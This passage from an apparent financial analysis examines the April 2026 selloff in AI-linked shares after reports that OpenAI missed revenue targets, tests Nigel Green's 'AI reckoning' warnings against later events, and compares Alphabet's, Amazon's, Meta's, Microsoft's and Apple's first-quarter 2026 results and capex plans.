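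OpenAI's contracts may be more flexible than this example suggests. Munster told Roytburg that they depended on OpenAI's growth rate, which would let the company buy less if it grew slowly. This flexibility would lower the risk that OpenAI goes bankrupt, but if OpenAI bought less, Oracle would lose revenue it had borrowed against, even though OpenAI had not breached its contract.

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to a two-week high on 28 April, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The Journal had not reported any missed payment, but share prices and borrowing costs can react years before a customer misses one. Doubts about OpenAI could therefore immediately raise the interest Oracle pays on new debt.

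Chipmakers depend on OpenAI indirectly, because companies such as Oracle order fewer chips if OpenAI needs less capacity. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also had direct deals with OpenAI, as suppliers or investors. Tunguz put the potential revenue from AMD's deal at $90 billion.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank was financially exposed to OpenAI as a shareholder. By the end of the year it would have invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, according to Business Standard. It had sold its shares in Nvidia and T-Mobile to raise money, and had considered borrowing against its holding in the chip designer Arm. OpenAI was an Arm customer, so bad news about OpenAI could reduce the value of SoftBank's stake and its potential collateral at the same time.

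OpenAI's shortfall did not necessarily mean that demand for AI was weak, however. The Journal reported that OpenAI had lost business to Google and Anthropic, which also needed data centres to serve their customers. Alphabet gained directly when people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. A supplier with many AI customers could make up lost OpenAI revenue elsewhere more easily than one that had built mainly for OpenAI.

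### Microsoft's revised agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had closer ties to OpenAI than any other hyperscaler did. It owned shares in OpenAI, was its main cloud supplier and sold its models. The two companies announced new terms on the same Monday as the Journal's report.

Until then, Microsoft had been the only large cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon and Google. Microsoft kept its licence to use OpenAI's models and other technology until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) said it was still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new OpenAI products would normally appear on Azure first.

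Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's 20% payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, but their total would now be capped at an undisclosed amount, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments would no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. This apparently ended an older arrangement under which parts of the partnership would lapse if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level at which AI matches human abilities across most kinds of work.

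If OpenAI met its $30 billion target for 2026, a 20% share would bring Microsoft $6 billion. If OpenAI reached $280 billion in 2030, Microsoft's share for that year would be $56 billion, unless the payments had already reached the limit. Microsoft had therefore given up some of what it would earn if OpenAI grew as planned, in return for more certain payments before then.

The loss of exclusivity could hurt Azure, since a business that wanted OpenAI's models no longer had to become a Microsoft customer. But Microsoft also needed OpenAI to bring in more revenue, because OpenAI made up nearly half of Microsoft's backlog. Selling through Amazon and Google let OpenAI reach companies that already used those clouds, and it might win back some of the business customers it had been losing to Anthropic.

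### Share prices on 28 April

SoftBank's shares fell almost 10% in Tokyo on Tuesday, before the American markets opened. In New York, Oracle closed down 4.1% and CoreWeave 5.8%, according to RTHK's *US stocks fall over renewed AI concerns* (2026). Among the chipmakers, Broadcom lost 4.4%, AMD 3.4% and Nvidia 1.6%, according to Oninvest's *Concerns about slowing OpenAI growth*. Some articles gave larger falls that don't match the closing prices, such as 7.7% for Oracle in The Next Web. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost 0.9%, its worst day in a month, while the S&P 500 fell 0.5% from its record to 7,138.80, according to KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026). OpenAI was not the only cause. Oil rose again that day, and after the long rally in chip shares, some investors were probably selling before the results anyway. But neither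 explains why SoftBank, CoreWeave and Oracle, which all depended heavily on OpenAI, fell so much further than the market.

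## Warnings before the results, and the replies

In December 2025, Nigel Green, founder and chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, began predicting an "AI reckoning" in which investors would stop paying for AI companies' plans and start demanding profits. The fall in AI shares on 28 April 2026 looked like what Green had described, but several analysts thought investors had misread the news about OpenAI.

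### Nigel Green's "AI reckoning"

According to George Prior, Green thought in spring 2023 that AI shares should be part of most investors' portfolios. His tone had changed by the results of late October 2025, when he said investors were rewarding discipline and punishing companies that overextended themselves on AI. ShareCafe's *Investors reward discipline, punish excess in AI-driven growth strategies*, which carried these remarks, described Alphabet and Amazon as the most credible winners from AI and said Meta and Microsoft faced a backlash.

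Green warned investors on 12 December, the day after Oracle's shares fell 11%. In DIY Investor's *The Great AI Reckoning is beginning for investors* (2025), he said that "the tolerance for assumption has ended" and predicted that companies would struggle to justify their share prices in 2026 if they could not explain how their spending would become profit. He expected companies that controlled their spending to do better.

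Green's Newsmax column of 27 January, *AI's Reckoning Starts This Week With Big Tech Earnings* (2026), listed rising revenue from AI, improving margins and disciplined spending as proof, and escalating costs, uncertain pricing power and delayed returns as evidence against the companies. Green also wanted to know whether they were charging for AI or subsidising it to win users. These are sensible things to look for, but he gave no thresholds, and a company can easily pass one test while failing another. Meta did so the next day, when it forecast faster sales growth and much higher capital spending.

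There is no known statement by Green from the week of the April results. His January tests fit April's figures well enough, but he wrote them for earlier results. His next dated warnings came in June and became frequent after that.

| Date | What had just happened | Green's main point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Oracle fell 11% | 2026 would reward control of spending |
| 27 January 2026 | Shares had risen before results | The results would be AI's first true test |
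| 23 June | Samsung, Intel and Nvidia fell sharply | Investors wanted "proof instead of promises" |
| 30 June | The Magnificent Seven lost $2.3 trillion in a month | Investors would favour only three of them within five years |
| 6 July | Investors were already moving money out of big tech | The move would continue for the rest of 2026 |
| 28 July | Samsung and SK Hynix each fell more than 9% | AI companies were financing one another |
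| 7 August | SpaceX fell 14% after strong results | Heavy spending no longer impressed investors |
| 13 August | The S&P 500 passed 7,700 | Slow depreciation was flattering profits |
| 23 November | The Nasdaq and the Dow had their worst week in over six years | AI's supporters had to prove their case |

Six of the nine statements followed a fall in share prices, so they were closer to commentary than to forecasts. deVere also has a commercial interest in them. It sells financial advice in 100 countries and had more than $12 billion under advisement, according to Newsmax. Investors are more likely to pay for advice if they believe that choosing shares has become harder. This gives Green a reason to comment whenever prices move, though it does not make him wrong.

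### How the predictions turned out

Green's December prediction was partly right. Investors did treat the big companies differently in 2026. After the July results, for example, Microsoft's shares rose 9% and Meta's fell 9%, according to IBTimes UK's *Wall Street Rewarded Microsoft 9% and Punished Meta 9%* (2026). But investors had already been selective in October 2025, and the winners kept changing. Amazon, one of the two favourites that autumn, fell heavily in February, the week after Meta jumped. Investors could not have picked the winners knowing only that the market would become more selective.

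Two other predictions are more specific. *$2.3 trillion wiped off Magnificent Seven as ‘great AI reckoning’ begins* (Financial Nigeria, 2026) gave Green's forecast that investors would narrow the Magnificent Seven to a "Magnificent Three" within five years, which nobody can check until 2031. *Mega-rotation out of Big Tech is on the cards* (Davison, 2026) reported that Green also expected investors to keep moving until the end of 2026 from big technology companies into banks, industry, healthcare, energy and cheaper shares. If so, those other shares should have held up when technology fell. In November, however, the Dow Jones index, which includes many banks and industrial companies, had its worst week in more than six years along with the Nasdaq. This is evidence against a simple rotation but does not rule one out, because the Dow also contains some large technology companies.

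Whether the broader warning was right depends on the date used to judge it. The S&P 500 rose about 8% between 28 April and mid-August, a gain that cautious investors would have missed. By 20 November all three main American indices were in correction, meaning at least 10% below a recent peak, and the Nasdaq was down for the year, according to IT-Online's *AI bulls must prove their case as Nasdaq futures roar back* (2026). Green then said that investors had taken AI's promise "largely on trust" for three years, although he had said in December 2025 that such trust was over.

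A warning repeated this often will eventually come before a fall. Suppose AI shares fall sharply in three months of a year and an adviser warns of a fall every month. A warning precedes all three falls, but the chance of a fall after any given warning is one in four, the same as for any month that year. Yet an undated Lusaka Times article, *AI whiplash forces investors to face deVere’s long-standing warnings*, treated a swing in AI shares as confirmation of what deVere had been warning about for more than six months.

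Green's reasons are more useful than his timing, although some were careless. On 28 July, in deVere Group's *AI trade dangerously financing itself, China just found the exit* (2026), he described Nvidia investing in OpenAI, OpenAI paying Oracle and Microsoft for computing, and those companies buying Nvidia's chips. He said the same dollar counted as revenue three times, but it counts only twice, because Nvidia's investment is not revenue for OpenAI. If Nvidia invests $10 billion and all of it passes through the loop, the cloud company and Nvidia each record $10 billion of sales. Sales at each stage are normal in any supply chain. This loop is worrying because it contains no outside customer, so someone has to keep investing until OpenAI's own customers pay enough to sustain it.

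Green also said OpenAI had publicly admitted that it might be unable to pay for its computing. But in April, at least, this was a private worry of OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the company publicly denied any problem.

deVere Group's *Record earnings are masking the market’s biggest risk* (2026), issued on 13 August while share prices were at records, made a better argument. Green said companies were depreciating AI hardware over five to six years, while independent estimates put its useful life at two to three. If those estimates were right, the annual depreciation charge should have been roughly twice as high. But Green did not identify the estimates, and his figure for infrastructure spending changed within a week. On 7 August, deVere Group's *the AI trade is fracturing fast and what to do now* (2026) compared roughly $400 billion of infrastructure spending with about $100 billion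 of AI revenue from businesses. Six days later, the firm put infrastructure spending at $650 billion. The two totals may cover different things, but the gap between spending and revenue depends heavily on which one is used.

### The cautious analysts of 28 and 29 April

Noah Weisberger, chief US equity strategist at BCA Research, told Krauskopf that he hoped investors would give the hyperscalers more than a quarter or two to turn their spending into cash, but doubted they would wait more than a year. He wanted to see the spending produce revenue growth within "the next couple of quarters", which meant the results due in July and October. His warning is more precise than most of Green's, and his test is easier to pass because revenue can grow while a company loses money on every sale.

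In *Questions About OpenAI's Spending to the Fore*, Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers asked whether AI's productivity gains justified the spending on data centres, and how a start-up with heavily negative cash flow would pay for its commitments (Sosnick, 2026). The first question concerns the whole industry and the second mainly OpenAI. He also put the second question to ChatGPT, and its answer was less confident about OpenAI's spending plans than many investors were, though this is not evidence about the company's accounts.

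Sosnick thought OpenAI might turn out like AOL, an early leader of the consumer internet that later companies overtook while the internet kept growing. But he warned that even if only OpenAI fell behind, the companies counting on its money would suffer, which fits the falls in Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares. He also thought any hint of lower spending by the hyperscalers could undo much of the rally in chip shares.

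Dan Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, told the Wall Street Journal that "the ice is really thin" and that any new doubt about OpenAI or Anthropic would cause a sell-off. His firm owned shares in Oracle, Broadcom and AMD, but he had not sold on Tuesday, according to *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's article. He thought the concern was limited, because IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments had just reported strong results.

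Tuesday's share prices gave some support to both readings. Microsoft rose 1% and Apple 1.2%, so investors were not selling every large company involved in AI. Software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce also rose. The Journal took that as a sign that the worry had not spread, but investors had feared since January that AI would replace ordinary software, so bad news for an AI company could lift Adobe's shares. Semiconductor shares fell 3.6%. Chipmakers also sell to OpenAI's rivals, so a fall that broad suggests that some investors doubted total demand, or at least wanted to take profits after the long rally.

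### Was it an overreaction?

Dan Ives, a technology analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that the fall was an overreaction and that Wedbush would "be buyers of Oracle". In its note, Wedbush said that demand for OpenAI's products remained very strong and disputed that growth was weakening. It gave little evidence for this and did not address whether OpenAI could pay Oracle.

Gene Munster, whose firm owned a stake in OpenAI, told Roytburg, "I think this is a true story," but called the response "an example of over-analyzing". He estimated that OpenAI's revenue was doubling each year and expected Codex, its coding tool, to sustain that pace. He thought serious developers were choosing Codex over Anthropic's Claude. If he was right, OpenAI missed its targets in the months before the improved Codex won customers back.

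OpenAI made a similar point when it agreed with a post in which Rittenhouse Research complained that the Journal had ignored the release of GPT-5.5 and the new version of Codex. Those releases are relevant to whether the shortfall would last, but not to whether OpenAI missed its targets early in the year. A revenue figure for April would have been better evidence, but none of them provided one.

Friar later told Bloomberg that OpenAI was seeing a "sheer wall of demand" and believed it was ahead of its revenue plan, as Saifutdinova reported for Oninvest. This appears to contradict the Journal, but OpenAI could be ahead of its plan for the year and still have missed several monthly targets. Friar also said that the way OpenAI reached its goals might change from one period to the next. Without seeing the plan or the targets, outsiders could not tell how much the two accounts conflicted.

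The television commentator Jim Cramer attacked the report's timing, two days before the hyperscalers' results, which Siebert quoted him as saying had the "exquisite precision of an evergreen hit job". The timing might be a clue to why people inside OpenAI talked to reporters, but it has no bearing on whether the company missed its targets. Munster, who had money at stake, thought the story was true.

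Sherwood News argued that share prices already reflected OpenAI's troubles, since investors had driven down the shares of companies close to OpenAI in late 2025 and for most of early 2026. But if prices had reflected those troubles fully, CoreWeave should not have fallen so far on Tuesday. The April rally may explain the drop, because it had lifted those companies' shares again and left them with further to fall.

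Todd Schoenberger of CrossCheck Management gave Dikshit and Chauhan of Reuters a simpler explanation: when a company associated with AI sells off, the effect spreads to others, whether or not that is warranted. It happened again in October, when another scare about OpenAI's revenue unsettled AI shares, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

### Lost customers or weaker demand?

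Allan Small, an investment adviser in Canada, gave the most common reply. He told Dikshit and Chauhan that OpenAI's reported problems did not mean the industry was slowing, and that perhaps there was "just more competition".

This is possible because a company's revenue is the size of its market multiplied by its share. Suppose OpenAI expects $30 billion, half of a $60 billion market. It will take in only $25 billion if it gets half of a $50 billion market or about 42% of a $60 billion one. Telling these cases apart requires competitors' figures as well, because competitors should also be falling short if the market is weak.

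They were not. Siebert put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $30 billion in April 2026, against about $25 billion for OpenAI. With the earlier figures for both companies, the totals are roughly these:

| Annualised revenue ($bn) | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 20 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| Both | 7 | 29 | 55 |
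| OpenAI's share of the two | 86% | 69% | 45% |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in about four months, while OpenAI was missing its monthly targets. If OpenAI had kept its 69% share, its revenue would have reached $38 billion, $13 billion more than it did. Some of Anthropic's customers might not have bought AI at all without Claude, so OpenAI did not necessarily lose all of that $13 billion to Anthropic. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general fall in demand.

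Siebert overstated the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic by saying that OpenAI had grown only 25% over the same fifteen months. OpenAI's revenue reached $20 billion only at the end of 2025, so that 25% covers about four months. Since the start of 2025, its revenue had roughly quadrupled, while Anthropic's had grown thirtyfold.

Siebert also reported that about 80% of OpenAI's paying business customers paid Anthropic as well, and took this to mean the market was expanding. Some of those customers may keep both products, but others may be trying both before they cancel one, in which case part of the combined revenue is temporary.

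Siebert's own example shows a weakness in the competition argument. The note describes a town whose only petrol station charges about a dollar a gallon more than the national average, and argues that competition would bring better products and lower prices. That would help drivers, but investors in AI are more like the station's owners. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete by cutting prices, people may use far more AI while the companies that sell it earn little. The hyperscalers are in a better position because they rent computing to several of these rivals.

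Siebert expected OpenAI to respond to Anthropic by spending more on computing. OpenAI would have wanted to, but the missed targets made the money harder to raise. Growth at Anthropic also does not necessarily help OpenAI's suppliers, because Anthropic may prefer Google's or Amazon's data centres to Oracle's.

OpenAI's missed targets are weak evidence about whether total demand was growing, but better evidence about whether particular contracts were safe. Demand could also keep growing extremely fast and still be too small to pay for everything the industry had ordered. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $55 billion, while OpenAI alone planned to spend an average of $120 billion a year on computing through 2030.

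### The shortage of computing

Some investors blamed a shortage of computing power. In a post on an investors' forum on 28 April, amit (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Andy Jassy of Amazon had all said they could grow faster with more of it. If OpenAI missed its targets because it lacked servers, the miss would be a reason to build more data centres.

A shortage probably did hold back sales across the industry. It does not explain well why OpenAI fell behind, because Anthropic grew much faster despite the same shortage. It also does not easily explain why ChatGPT subscribers cancelled, unless they left because the service was slow or limited their usage. The Journal's report did not break down their reasons.

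On 12 August, Porter (2026) wrote in *Mag 7 earnings* that the hyperscalers still described a shortage of computing capacity, rather than weak customer demand, as the main limit on their growth. That supports those who dismissed April's fears of weak demand. But the hyperscalers had a reason to say so, since it justified their spending. The shortage also depends on price. If OpenAI had to charge enough to cover its costs, some of its customers would buy less, and the shortage would ease.

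A shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence of a shortage in 2028, when many of the data centres under construction in 2026 would open. If companies all order more capacity during a shortage, they can easily end up with too much.

### What the results could show

The hyperscalers' results covered January to March, when OpenAI reportedly missed its targets. If demand for AI had weakened generally, growth at their cloud divisions should have begun to slow.

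Expectations were high. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, called the results "the first real stress test for the AI trade", much as Green had described January's. Zawya's *Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Apple face AI test* said AWS was expected to grow about 28%, above the 25% consensus that Reuters cited. It also reported that AWS had $15 billion of annualised revenue from AI. Even if that doubled, it would be far below the $200 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2026.

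In *Tech earnings face a market test*, UBS looked for three things in the results: healthy profits from the companies' older businesses, which paid for the construction; capex aimed at real bottlenecks, such as power and chip packaging; and firmer evidence of returns, such as better pricing or strong cloud growth. The bank still expected technology shares to rise further.

| Evidence | Would suggest OpenAI's problem was its own | Would suggest a wider problem |
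|---|---|---|
| Cloud growth | At or above forecasts at all three providers | Slower growth despite new capacity |
| Backlog | Growth from many customers | Growth mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Cloud margins | Stable or rising despite depreciation | Falling because of price cuts |
| Capacity | Customers still waiting for servers | Idle servers or falling rental prices |

A large new Anthropic contract in a cloud provider's backlog would support Small's view that customers were moving between AI companies. But if the provider had also invested in Anthropic, the contract would do much less to ease Green's concern about circular financing.

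Capex guidance would be even harder to interpret. UBS expected the largest spenders to keep it broadly stable. An increase could reflect new customer orders, higher memory prices, or each company's fear of falling behind the others. Only new orders would be clearly good news for the hyperscalers' shareholders.

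## What the five companies reported on 29 and 30 April

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their January to March results after the market closed on 29 April. Google Cloud, AWS and Azure all grew faster than in the previous quarter, and the companies' spending plans for 2026 totalled more than most analysts had expected. The figures in the table come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026), Meta (2026), Microsoft (2026) and Amazon's press release.

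| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn) | 109.9 | 181.5 | 56.3 | 82.9 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 22% | 17% | 33% | 18% |
| Operating income ($bn) | 39.7 | 23.9 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| Cloud revenue ($bn) | 20.0 | 37.6 | none | 54.5 |
| Cloud growth | 63% | 28% | none | 29% (Azure alone: 40%) |
| Capex in the quarter ($bn) | 35.7 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Earlier capex guidance for 2026 ($bn) | 175–185 | 200 | 115–135 | none given |
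| New capex guidance for 2026 ($bn) | 180–190 | 200 | 125–145 | about 190 |

The cloud figures are not fully comparable. Microsoft's $54.5 billion includes subscriptions to its office software, and the company gave only a growth rate for Azure. Amazon bought $44.2 billion of property and equipment, but the table deducts almost $1 billion of sale proceeds and incentives to match how Amazon's 2025 total was usually quoted.

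### Alphabet

Google Cloud's revenue grew by 63% from a year earlier, up from 48% in the previous quarter and above the 50.1% analysts had expected. This added nearly $8 billion in quarterly revenue. AWS, which is almost twice as large, added a little over $8 billion. The gap between the two increases shrank from over $1 billion in the previous quarter to about half a billion.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said AI products for businesses, including the Gemini models, contributed most to the growth. Rented AI chips and ordinary cloud services also contributed. Alphabet bought the security company Wiz in March and counts its revenue in Google Cloud, but it owned Wiz for only part of one month of the quarter, so Wiz can explain little of the increase.

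Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had had enough computing capacity. Outsiders cannot check how much higher it would have been, but cloud revenue growth sped up by 15 percentage points during the shortage, which suggests that customers took new capacity about as quickly as Alphabet could add it.

Pichai also said that Alphabet allocates computing capacity first to Google DeepMind, its research laboratory, because every other product depends on its models. The company then plans capacity for Search, YouTube and cloud customers according to the return it expects on each. Alphabet's own research therefore causes some of the shortage cloud customers face.

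Google Cloud's growth will become harder to interpret in 2027. Alphabet has begun selling its AI chips (TPUs) to a few customers for use in their own data centres. It expects a small part of the revenue from these sales late in 2026 and most of it in 2027. The amount will vary with delivery dates, so a jump in cloud revenue could be due solely to a large chip shipment.

Search advertising, which is three times as large as the cloud business, grew 19% to $60.4 billion. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, credited AI along with retail and financial advertisers, a helpful exchange rate, and good results across many parts of the business. More than 30% of customers' spending on search advertising now goes through AI-run campaigns. Schindler said advertisers using them got more sales or sign-ups for the same money, but he gave no figure for the improvement. Advertisers that adopt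 new tools early may also be better at advertising, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI.

Alphabet raised both ends of its capex range by $5 billion to cover investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data-centre projects that it acquired in March. Ashkenazi said capex would "significantly increase" again in 2027. A 25% increase, for example, would take it to between $225 billion and $238 billion. When Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether current spending was enough to serve the cloud backlog, Ashkenazi promised more detail on a later call.

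### Microsoft

Azure grew 40% (39% without exchange-rate effects), which matched the analysts' consensus and beat Microsoft's own guidance of 37% to 38%. On its call with analysts, Microsoft (2026) attributed the better result to capacity that had opened earlier in the quarter than planned. The company added a gigawatt of capacity in three months, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site in Wisconsin opened six weeks early, but only in April, so it did not affect these results.

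Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected Azure to grow 39% to 40% in the next quarter and slightly faster in the second half of 2026. She also expected capacity to remain short "at least through 2026". Microsoft had already postponed the expected end of the shortage more than once, and investors could take the new date as a sign of strong demand or of slow construction.

The shortage also reflects Microsoft's choices. Hood said that the company also needs new servers for its own applications, for research and to replace old machines, which leaves fewer for Azure's customers, and she expected that pressure to continue. Investors had complained about this in January. Microsoft now had better evidence to justify using some of the chips for its own applications, since paid Copilot subscriptions had risen from about 15 million to more than 20 million.

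Microsoft's capex was $31.9 billion, down from $37.5 billion in the previous quarter. Hood attributed the fall to the timing of construction and leases, and forecast more than $40 billion for April to June. About two-thirds of the quarter's spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The rest went on assets, such as buildings, that Microsoft expects to use for 15 years or more.

Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein told Hood that investors were nervous because capex was growing so much faster than revenue. She replied that long-lived assets and large leases distort the comparison, and that equipment takes time to install before it generates revenue. Both points are fair, but they explain only a limited delay in revenue. If two-thirds of the money buys processors that start generating revenue soon after installation, most of the revenue from 2026's purchases should be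 visible during 2027.

Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked "who's paying for all this", since his bank's surveys of technology managers showed no increase in their overall budgets. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that AI agents would pay for themselves by lowering a customer's costs or raising its sales. Microsoft is therefore moving from a fixed price per user towards a price per user plus a charge for usage. If Nadella is right, the money can come from wages and other budgets, which are much larger than software budgets. But customers can cut usage-based spending quickly if the savings do not appear, whereas a subscription normally runs until its renewal date.

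### Amazon

AWS revenue grew 28% to $37.6 billion, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. This beat the 25% consensus, though some previews had forecast growth that high. Amazon's total sales rose 17%, or 15% excluding exchange-rate effects, and its operating income rose from $18.4 billion to $23.9 billion.

Some of AWS's largest new agreements will affect later years. OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will secure up to five gigawatts. Amazon also released an OpenAI model in a limited preview, two days after OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of their exclusive arrangement. AWS's 28% growth therefore did not include this new business from OpenAI. Its future growth will depend more on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay.

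Amazon spent $44.2 billion in cash on property and equipment during the quarter, 77% more than a year earlier. That understates how quickly it was building, because the amount of property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for also rose by $9.9 billion. Together the two figures come to about $54 billion, a pace of more than $200 billion a year. The unpaid bills would appear in the cash figures of later quarters.

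Amazon's press release gave no full-year capex forecast. Fortune (2026) still described the plan as $200 billion for AI, robots, semiconductors and satellites. Only part of that is AI spending, though the whole amount is often quoted as such. Amazon already had more than 250 internet satellites in orbit and planned over 20 more launches in the next year.

Amazon forecast sales of $194 billion to $199 billion for April to June, well above the first quarter, but operating income of only $20 billion to $24 billion. At the midpoints of these ranges, its operating margin would fall from about 13% to 11%. Higher depreciation probably explains some of the drop. The forecast includes Prime Day, an annual discount sale that raises revenue at lower margins.

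### Meta

Meta's revenue grew 33%, at the top of the range it had forecast in January. Exchange rates contributed about four percentage points of that growth. The company showed 19% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together account for the 33% rise in advertising revenue (1.19 × 1.12 = 1.33).

AI may have helped with both. Susan Li, the finance chief, said in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that better ranking had increased the time people spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by 10%. She also said a new advertising system had increased conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that follow an advertisement, by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram. To limit computing costs, the system uses a larger, more expensive model only when it estimates a high chance of a conversion.

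These were the best signs Meta gave of a return, and they all came from its existing business. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Mark Zuckerberg what he would watch over the next 12 to 24 months to make sure the new spending earned a healthy return. Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question". He said Meta first builds a good model, then turns it into a product that many people use, and only then focuses on making money from it and lowering its cost. He did not think Meta had "a very precise plan" for how each product would grow month to month, but he was comfortable with the quality of Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new AI laboratory, and with people's use of the assistant built on it.

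Meta built its social networks this way, attracting users before it sold much advertising. But the answer included no amount, no date and no result that would count as failure. After a year, Zuckerberg could call the plan a success by pointing to a better model and more users, even if the products had earned almost nothing.

Li said the new infrastructure would train future models and, most importantly, run agents for people and businesses. Meta's business agents were handling more than 10 million conversations a week, up from one million at the start of the year, but most businesses used them for free. Meta's measurable gains came from advertising, while much of the new capacity was for products with little or no revenue. Good advertising results therefore did not show that the additional spending would be profitable.

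Meta had spent $72.2 billion on capex in 2025 (Gerut, 2026), so the new range of $125 billion to $145 billion meant an increase of 73% to 101%. The range was above analysts' consensus (S&P Global, 2026). Meta left its forecast for total expenses in 2026 unchanged, at $162 billion to $169 billion. The capex forecast could change without changing the expense forecast because capex enters expenses gradually, as depreciation. If Meta spends an extra $10 billion on servers and uses them for five and a half years, depreciation is about $1.8 billion for a full year, and much less in 2026 if the servers arrive late in the year.

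Capex also leaves out computing that Meta rents. New cloud contracts and agreements to buy infrastructure raised its contractual commitments by $107 billion in the quarter, more than five times its capex. Li would not give a figure for 2027, but said Meta had repeatedly underestimated how much computing it needed. If it ordered too much, she said, it could open the capacity more slowly or spend less in later years. This would limit further losses, but Meta would not get back what it had paid for chips that were becoming obsolete and would still owe money under its contracts.

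Meta was saving money elsewhere. It planned to cut jobs in May and bought back none of its shares in the quarter, after spending $12.8 billion on buybacks a year earlier.

### Apple

Apple reported on 30 April that its revenue had risen 17% to $111.2 billion, a record for the March quarter. Apple (2026) also announced that it might buy back up to $100 billion of its shares. Its net profit rose from $24.8 billion to $29.6 billion, and its gross margin was 49.3%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Breaking 2Q 2026 Results* (2026).

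Apple paid only $2.4 billion for property and equipment in the last three months of 2025, according to its *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The book value of its property and equipment rose only from $49.8 billion to $50.1 billion in the six months to March, according to Apple's *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026). The same figure for Meta rose by more than $18 billion in three months.

The AI boom still affected Apple, which needed the same suppliers. iPhone revenue rose 22% to $57 billion, but Apple could not get enough processors to meet demand. TSMC, which makes those processors, uses the same advanced production process for AI chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, also expected "significantly higher memory costs" in the next quarter, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

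### The $725 billion total

After the results, commentators widely quoted a total of up to $725 billion for the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex. That figure uses the top of each company's range. The table compares it with JPMorgan's pre-results figure of $660 billion, which included an estimate for Microsoft.

| Company | JPMorgan, before the results ($bn) | Top of April guidance ($bn) | Change ($bn) |
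|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 185 | 190 | +5 |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Meta | 135 | 145 | +10 |
| Microsoft | 140 | 190 | +50 |
| Total | 660 | 725 | +65 |

The total is $695 billion if Alphabet and Meta spend only the low end of their ranges. "Up to $725 billion" is therefore accurate, but a headline saying the companies will spend $725 billion is accurate only if both reach their upper limit. The $725 billion in Jamie Dimon's April letter covered five companies, so the match is a coincidence.

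Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, while the other three companies use the calendar year. Hood said explicitly that the $190 billion was for calendar 2026, so it can be added to the total without adjustment.

Microsoft spent $34.9 billion, $37.5 billion and $31.9 billion in the first three quarters of the financial year ending in June 2026 and expected to spend a little over $40 billion in the fourth, or about $144 billion altogether. Mistakenly using that figure instead of the $190 billion would reduce the four companies' total to about $679 billion. Treating the $190 billion as a forecast for the financial year beginning in July 2026 would also be a mistake, because it would push half of it into 2027 and obscure how sharply Microsoft planned to increase its spending within months.

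The companies also define capex slightly differently. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease (a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase) when it begins, while Meta counts only the repayments on such leases during the year. Microsoft's new finance leases came to $4.7 billion in the quarter. The different definitions can therefore shift the total by several billion dollars, but they cannot account for a $65 billion increase.

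### Dearer components and extra capacity

Higher prices explain about half of that increase. Hood said component prices accounted for roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion. In its written guidance, Meta attributed its $10 billion increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to the cost of data centres for future years. Zuckerberg said "most" of the increase came from components, particularly memory. Higher prices therefore added $5 billion to $10 billion at Meta, and $30 billion to $35 billion at the two companies together.

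Of the remaining $30 billion to $35 billion, $5 billion is Alphabet's investment connected with Intersect, and less than $5 billion is Meta's additional data-centre costs. Microsoft accounts for about $25 billion, because its plan exceeded JPMorgan's estimate by that much after allowing for component prices. Most of this probably means more computing capacity, although some of it may only mean that JPMorgan's estimate was too low.

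The calculation depends on what JPMorgan had assumed. Memory prices were already rising when the bank made its estimate, and if it had allowed for them, prices explain less than half of the increase. Microsoft's plan was $38 billion above the more recent average analyst forecast of $152 billion. Component prices could account for about two-thirds of that difference, leaving $13 billion for extra capacity.

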